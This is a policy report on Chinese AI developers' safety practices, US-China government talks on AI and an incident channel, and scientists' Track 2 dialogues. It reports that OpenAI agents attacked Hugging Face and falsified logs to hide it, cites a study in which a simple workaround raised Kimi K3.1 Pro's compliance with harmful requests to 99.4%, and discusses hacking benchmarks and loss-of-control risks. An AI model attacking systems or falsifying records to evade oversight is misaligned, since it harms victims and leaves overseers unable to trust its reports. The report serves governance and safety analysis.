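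It then measured what the removal had done. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

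| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal took away only about a sixth of the hacking ability the model had gained since Kimi K3, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. But the released model fails about twice as often as the unfiltered one, 19% of the time against 9.5%. The removal also moved Kimi from above DeepSeek's open model to below it.

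That order matters because of the principle Moonshot announced. The company said that its open weights should not advance the frontier of AI hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Few developers of open models have put a real commitment like this in writing. But the limit rises each time an American company releases a closed model that is better at hacking. Moonshot's principle then lets it publish better weights too, and it can't monitor or ban the people who run them, as the American company can with its own users.

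The loss of hacking skill doesn't seem to have made the model much worse at coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot did not publish the unfiltered version's coding score, which would have shown the effect directly. If the effect is as small as it looks, other developers have little excuse for not trying the same thing.

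Moonshot may have done this to stay clear of export controls that Beijing had proposed a week before the release, which would ban sending some AI hacking technology abroad. But the work on the training data almost certainly began before the draft was public. Moonshot was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. The company had several reasons to look responsible, and it may also have been sincerely worried about what its model might do.

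K3.1 Pro also refuses most harmful requests when users make them directly. In tests for the research group FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple workaround.

Refusals that fail this easily are poor protection, and users of an open-weight model can strip them out anyway. Removing the knowledge itself should last longer, because an attacker has to train the model to regain the skill. Moonshot chose the right kind of safeguard for an open model but used only a little of it.

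### Staged releases and a new department

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, in what Concordia AI describes as a staged release. In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if early users find something alarming. For an open-weight model, the last step, publishing the weights, matters most because the developer can't undo it.

Moonshot also launches its models before releasing their weights. Kimi K3 was available through the company's own service from mid-July, with the weights due by 27 July, and K3.1 Pro's weights were due 12 days after launch. Even a short gap can be useful. The American and British institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline for the weights. But staging is a safeguard, rather than just a launch schedule, only if a bad result in those days would make the company hold back the weights.

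ByteDance has a new safety department, which Concordia AI covered in October, and is expanding its safety testing, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The department would be stronger evidence that ByteDance takes safety seriously if its head could delay a launch over the sales team's objections.

Company leaders are talking more about safety, too. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, points to DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie, who have both spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tang has also said that Zhipu aims to build superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

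### What outside testers found

The joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 ran the same tests on American models, so their results can be compared. The test on real flaws in Chrome gave models credit for each stage between crashing the program and taking it over. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to NIST, both well behind the leading American models. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. One of the two strongest closed models finished the whole attack in six of its ten attempts, and the other in seven.

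These scores measure ability, so a low score is not evidence that a company takes safety seriously. The evaluation shows that Kimi K3 would help with hacking. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show how often the public versions of those models would have refused.

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop working exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models' safeguards did. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

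CAICT, which belongs to China's own industry ministry, reached conclusions similar to CAISI's. That matters because a sceptic in Beijing could object that CAISI belongs to a government that wants Chinese models to look dangerous. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek) and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes in only 53.7% of cases.

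CAICT mostly hides which model got which score (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026), so customers can't avoid the worst one. The tests also didn't include American models. For the 2026 round, companies register to have their models assessed, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. CAICT also has a central role in the industry's safety commitments, so it is well placed to say publicly which companies are keeping them.

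Concordia AI tests Chinese and American models side by side on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform's risk index covers risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and combines a model's ability at dangerous tasks with the strength of its safeguards. A very capable model can therefore get a low risk score if it reliably refuses to misuse its abilities.

In the platform's first report, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose over a year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families' scores stayed low in all four areas, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and later declined. GPT and Claude were among the most capable models of the time, so their low scores must have come from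 better safeguards. This is probably the best evidence for an American lead in safeguards, and it comes from a group with offices in Beijing. The later declines also suggest that Chinese developers can reduce their models' risk when they work on it.

The 2026 results are less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. After launching a second version of the platform on 19 July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had passed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the platform, and the indices can also rise as models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same.

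### Too little concern, or too little money?

Chinese companies may have weaker safeguards because they care less about safety, or because they lack the resources for better ones. The second explanation has some merit. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company that is turning away paying customers will be reluctant to give chips to a safety team. Testing agents also takes a lot of computing capacity. The simulated network attack allowed each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or up to a billion tokens in total.

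A shortage of resources explains the companies' silence about safety results much less well. Publishing a result that a company already has takes almost no resources, and DeepSeek reportedly has some. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are among the richest companies in China, yet SemiAnalysis's finding about missing dangerous-capability tests also covers them. Moonshot, despite its trouble finding chips, compared its model with an unfiltered version and published both scores.

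A lack of trained people was probably a bigger problem a few years ago than it is now. Chinese institutions went from publishing about 11 papers a month on frontier AI safety to 26 within a year, according to Concordia AI's count in 2025. Many of the researchers presumably work at universities, but companies can hire them.

A third explanation, that companies do the safety work someone checks, fits the evidence better than the other two. Regulators require content tests before a public release, and the national standard for those tests has 31 categories of risk, so the companies must already employ people who know how to evaluate a model. CAICT itself has observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones concentrate more on frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, says the rules don't require regular red teaming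 of frontier models and rely instead on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government (quoted in ChinAI). If this explanation is right, a single new requirement from Beijing could change company practice faster than years of foreign persuasion would.

Better evidence could settle much of this. If lack of money is the main problem, Alibaba and ByteDance should do clearly better than Moonshot and Zhipu on the same safeguard tests. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 hints at the opposite, since a fairly small company made the most robust Chinese open-weight model CAISI had tested, but that is one model. Figures for the share of staff and chips each company devotes to safety would also help, because a poor company that uses a tenth of its computing power for safety tests is taking safety more seriously than a rich one that uses a hundredth.

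Outsiders could also offer to test a model before release at their own expense, to rule out cost as a company's reason for not testing. A company that is only short of chips should accept. One that distrusts foreign testers might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, so a Chinese laboratory would have to make the offer as well. The most convincing evidence that a company takes safety seriously would be a decision to postpone a launch because of its own test results, without an order from a regulator.

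## What have official US-China talks on AI produced?

As of early December 2026, three years of official talks have produced one written sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue known to have met once, and an agreement to set up an alert channel that still has no published rules. Nothing agreed so far requires companies in either country to do anything. The talks matter because a foreign government would use them to ask Beijing for an order that could quickly change Chinese companies' safety practices.

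Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes afterwards. The two versions don't always match.

| Meeting | Who led it | Result on AI | Where it is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Biden and Xi | Agreement to start government talks | Both readouts |
| Geneva, May 2024 | White House and State Department officials; Chinese foreign ministry | No agreement | Separate readouts |
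| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both readouts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to open a new dialogue | Bessent's remarks; Chinese foreign ministry |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng | First talks; American proposal for an alert mechanism | Bessent's remarks; Chinese commerce ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A standing dialogue and an incident channel | White House fact sheet; Chinese foreign ministry |
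| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Remarks by Trump and Bessent |

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside on 15 November 2023. The White House wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems. Beijing had published its initiative on global AI governance a month earlier and wanted a say in the rules. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the agreement modest and said the two sides had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

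The US and China held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch and says the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The Americans also raised Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August, officials still spoke of a second round at a suitable time, but none took place before Biden left office.

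The two governments could have fixed the mismatch between their delegations by sending different people the next time, though it may explain why the meeting went poorly. A bigger obstacle was probably that Beijing wanted relief from chip controls, which Washington regarded as a national security matter and would not negotiate. The American election that November also gave Chinese officials little reason to settle anything with an outgoing president.

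Biden and Xi reached one more agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their readouts in nearly the same words. It is the clearest understanding on AI the two countries have reached, because it covers a single decision and it is obvious who has to comply.

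The Lima commitment was also easy to make, since neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. And it doesn't cover AI in the warning systems used to detect an attack. If such a system raised a false alarm and a president had ten minutes to respond, the commitment would still be met because the president would control the decision.

### Trade negotiators take over

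The two governments then held no dedicated AI talks until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Trade officials kept meeting in the meantime, while the two countries fought and then paused a tariff war, and had reached their eighth round of talks by then. Finance and trade officials probably run the AI talks now because they already had a working channel that both presidents supported.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the official AI talks. According to an account from Fudan University, the American side hoped before the visit to launch a dialogue on AI and a formal channel for communicating about it, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two governments were discussing arrangements for the visit. Bessent was the first to say publicly that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, several days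 after the summit, as reported in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Beyond AI, the two accounts of the Beijing summit left out different things. For example, the American fact sheet named rare earths but the main Chinese readout did not, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Both governments said they were building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, Guo added "respect" before those terms. Chinese diplomats often use that word when they object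 to American pressure on Taiwan or technology, so the addition may matter to them.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first AI talks of Trump's presidency in New York around 20 September. The plan in July had reportedly been to discuss both the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by the race to build them (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

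China's commerce ministry said much less, perhaps partly because there was little to report. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesman described the trade agenda in detail, including tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment, but gave the AI dialogue one sentence. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 quoted people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specific issues in November.

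### The Washington agreement

Trump and Xi met for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse of AI. By the same account, Trump agreed that they should "maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so at that point the only official record of what Trump said in private came from Beijing.

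Hours before the meeting, Trump wrote in a public post that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The post is consistent with the readout if Trump was willing to talk but did not want new rules. But Xi was calling for joint work against misuse, so it is hard to believe that he also wanted to leave AI as it was.

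Late on 25 September, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry announced both in similar terms, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times).

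The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both sides treat the terms as synonyms. But someone who later wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that it didn't involve superintelligence, because in ordinary English the word means a system far more capable than people, and today's agents don't clearly qualify.

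The two governments also differed over what the Dialogue was for. China presents it as one part of a wider system for governing AI, and the United States has ruled out joining the rest of that system. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the Dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, and he replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

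At the same summit, the leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That may matter for AI too, since news of an accident involving a weapon would probably go through military channels before it reached the Treasury.

### Shenzhen

Bessent expected the November discussions to cover how to keep human judgement in command, as well as the exchange of testing methods. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

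Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures.

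Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when the first reports appeared.

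The main evidence of what the United States believes it agreed to is what Trump and Bessent told journalists. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would require or when anyone would negotiate them. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into definitions.

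It was still a change from September, when Trump's only guardrail was the Justice Department. But he had not accepted international rules in general. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart the leaders still were in public on the day they met. Trump seems willing to accept limits he has arranged personally with Xi, but opposed to those from an international body.

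The other result concerned military AI. Bessent told the business channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His account is the only public source for this agreement, and VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's line about human control is consistent with the agreement, but he has been saying the same about AI in general since at least July.

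Bessent also described it in two ways. His first version covers "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer could comply with that version by approving the start of a campaign and leaving every later strike to software. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because a person who glances at a recommendation and presses a button is involved.

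Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He said China's military wants AI because it speeds up decisions. Keeping people involved slows them down, so the understanding would require commanders to give up some of that speed. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

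The Lima sentence covers much less, but it is better evidence of a real agreement because both governments wrote it down. The Shenzhen understanding could become more important if the two sides specified in a published text which operations count as major and what the human has to do. Until then, a future American administration or Chinese defence minister could truthfully say that there was no commitment to keep.

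### Did the Dialogue meet in November?

The US-China meeting on AI planned for 27 November probably did not take place in any form that the two governments wanted to publicise. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing the meeting through their trade talks. Three days before it, Caixin still described the next round as due in November, alongside an article by Gilad Abiri, who argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

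There was no public sign by 5 December that the meeting had gone ahead. Both sides issued public statements within days of the New York talks, so a week of silence suggests a delay. But the negotiators may have met quietly, or decided to count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. A delay of a few weeks would matter mainly because the September agreement left the practical details of the incident channel to the November round, which was the first chance to settle them.

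Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. An agreed text on the channel or the guardrails would be a clear step forward, but trade may take up most of their time because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January.

### What the incident channel still lacks

A working channel needs an agreed definition of an incident, named contacts on each side, a duty to answer, and a way to check what the other side says. The two governments have announced none of these.

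Experts disagree about what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggested that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. July's attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's definition but might well not meet Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel is mainly useful for accidents, because a government is very unlikely to report an attack it launched deliberately.

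EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements named no staff for the alert channel and did not specify what would follow an alert. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutions. CAISI would be a natural choice on the American side, while the Chinese government would have to choose among several bodies. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff would also need a way to contact them at any hour.

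Bessent, the American negotiator, said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings. Neither government would be obliged to send one or to reply. 玉渊谭天, a state media commentary account, called for a stricter channel, with rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they don't comply. The account doesn't speak for Chinese negotiators.

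Confirming the facts is the hardest part. In July, the OpenAI agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, so for a while even OpenAI might have been unable to give a reliable account. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. The agent's records would be the best evidence, but they could also expose company secrets and weaknesses in the victim's network. Triolo says the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

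Triolo thinks the first step is to require the big AI companies to report to their own governments. China already requires this of its companies, though the details of the requirement and how well companies comply are unclear. The United States has no single federal regulator to collect the reports.

### What happened to earlier hotlines

Journalists and officials have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was really a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Operators on both sides tested it every hour, so they knew that it worked and that someone was at the other end.

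The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but the United States has struggled to get an answer in a crisis. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior officials. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated White House policy on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

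That explanation suggests that the problem is mostly political and that better equipment would do little to solve it. Chinese officials have often made talks conditional on the other side's good behavior, while American officials consider talks most necessary when relations are bad. Some Chinese strategists also worry that reliable crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

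Beijing has also withdrawn whole channels as punishment. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it suspended several military exchanges, including talks on safety at sea, and restored them only after the Woodside summit. The two militaries held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, where they reviewed how well their rules for encounters at sea and in the air had worked over the past year and set the agenda for the following year's working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

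A closer precedent for the AI channel is the cyber agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi made in September 2015. It called for timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. On paper, this obliged each government to respond, which the AI channel does not. But the regular meetings that supported the agreement lapsed after 2017, and the obligation had little practical force without them.

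An AI alert might be more likely to be answered than a call about a military collision, because the country whose model had escaped would be calling and the country at risk would have good reason to pick up. The danger would then be that nobody calls, because an official is embarrassed or a company has kept the escape quiet. But if Chinese engineers found an unknown agent in a power grid and called Washington to ask whose it was, Washington might be the side that doesn't answer.

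If staff used the AI channel every week for test messages and minor reports, they would have less reason to see a serious alert as an admission of guilt, and they would notice quickly if the other side had stopped responding. But the channel is tied to the trade talks, so it is vulnerable in the same way the military exchanges were in 2022. If China retaliates over chips in January, it could suspend the channel before anyone has used it.

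## What have scientists and unofficial channels achieved?

During the 28 months without official AI talks, scientists and former officials from both countries kept meeting. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 because the participants can't commit their governments to anything, unlike in Track 1 talks between governments. The participants have produced an agreed list of dangers, a shared research agenda and a Chinese body for foreign safety institutes to talk to. There is some evidence that they influenced how Chinese officials talk about AI, but very little that they changed any binding rule.

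### Five dialogues

The best-known channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two of its founders, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua. At each meeting the participants write and sign a statement. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for London, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

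| Meeting | Subject | What the signers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Extreme risks in general | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
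| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can check |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled attacks | Joint prevention of cyber and biological misuse |

The signers have grown more alarmed. In 2023 they wrote that future systems might escape human control. By 2025 they wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' safety efforts and tended to do so. In London they predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states.

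The Beijing red lines have proved a good list of dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, roughly the behavior the scientists had wanted to rule out two years earlier. By then, no government had turned the red lines into a rule.

Some signers have influence over Chinese companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, runs the AI institute at CAICT and chairs a working group of the industry alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety pledges. In both cities the scientists also presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI, says the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". However, FAR.AI's founder took part in the meeting, and the officials'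 enthusiasm doesn't commit them to anything.

### A research agenda and a report

Singapore's government has convened a larger group twice, in April 2025 and May 2026, to agree on which safety problems researchers should work on first. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei took part alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

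The contributors could agree partly because the document requires no concessions. It lists research problems, such as how to test a model that can detect testing, and how to remove dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model so that users can't easily train it back in. The contributors argue that countries can share much of this work without losing much competitive advantage. They also say that developers could have used existing methods to prevent many recent incidents, so better research won't help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

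Chinese scientists have also worked on the International AI Safety Report. For the first edition, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Governments nominate the panel, but the experts have full discretion over the content, according to Bengio and colleagues. The United States backed the first edition but was more reluctant than China about the second. It commented on drafts and declined to sign, as Bengio confirmed in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), while China nominated a panel member.

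### Shanghai every July

The World AI Conference (WAIC) lets these scientists address Chinese officials. The number of sessions on safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). But in 2025, for the first time, one of the main sessions was about safety. There, the head of CAICT warned that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At another main session, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, said that AI that runs its own training could escape human control.

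Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI, also met Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo, just before the conference. The official summary mentions safety but not which risks they discussed.

Some of the most practical Track 2 work happens in private. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by Fu Ying, has long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. During WAIC 2025, it joined Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford researchers and others in a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants could repeat what they heard but not say who said it. That rule helps people speak frankly but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the workshop achieved anything.

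### A counterpart without staff

Several of the same people helped create CnAISDA, China's self-described counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues trace the idea to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later the Party leadership set a goal of building a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then founded institutes and put up websites, some of which claimed to represent a Chinese national institute.

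The organisers settled on a network, which spared the government from picking a winner. According to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), eight institutions founded it:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
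- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both affiliated with the industry ministry

CnAISDA can bring people together and present a Chinese position abroad. At WAIC 2026 it hosted more than 70 people, including American and British conference delegates and science officials from foreign embassies, to discuss test methods and whether countries could recognise each other's standards. It has no known power to make a company hand over a model. In mid-2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In June 2025 its exact relationship to the government was unclear. In July an official of the state planning agency confirmed that the government had supported its creation.

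If British testers wanted China to adopt a shared test of hacking skill, they might have to deal with four bodies: Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the engineers; CAICT, which certifies models; TC260, which writes the standards; and CAC, which can make companies comply. Only the first two are among CnAISDA's founders. Zeng Yi runs a separate safety institute in Beijing and co-leads an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference (2026), where in March he chaired a discussion among more than 50 experts from around the world.

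American officials have further reasons for caution. BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to it, and part of CCID works with the military industry. Singapore has had fewer difficulties and has tested models together with BAAI.

Paul Triolo argues in Graylin and colleagues that foreigners were probably wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing also spreads responsibility for semiconductors and biotechnology across overlapping bodies. But a foreign official with an urgent warning still needs a single point of contact.

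### Did the scientists' ideas reach official texts?

Chinese leaders now use some of the same language as the scientists, but most of the apparent cases of influence are not good evidence that the dialogues worked. Good evidence would be a fairly distinctive idea that appeared in official texts only after the scientists proposed it.

Xi's call for AI to remain "always under human control" uses nearly the same words that the science ministry published in 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. Those words came from an advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who later signed several IDAIS statements. So a Chinese academic probably shaped official language, but before IDAIS existed.

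On emergencies, the Venice statement at most reinforced an idea that Chinese diplomats already had. China's UN ambassador asked for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Venice signers called for emergency preparedness in September 2024, and seven months later the Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response".

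Timing is also the only evidence linking the Beijing red lines to the official declaration that followed four months later. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness", but that wording is too general to show that the red lines influenced it. Fu Ying had led work on principles of safe and controllable AI as early as 2019, so similar language predates the red lines.

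The incident channel is a similar case. The United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security 14 months after the private workshop on crisis coordination (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The idea may have come from the workshop, but the attack on Hugging Face is a simpler explanation.

Red lines are the best example of an idea that may have passed from IDAIS to a Chinese institution. IDAIS participants discussed red lines in Beijing and early-warning thresholds in Venice, and Yao and Xue signed both statements. When CnAISDA later launched in Paris, it called for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warnings about AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The wording is fairly distinctive, and Yao and Xue probably brought the ideas to CnAISDA. But CnAISDA is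 not a ministry, and TC260 has so far only promised to study common principles for catastrophic risks.

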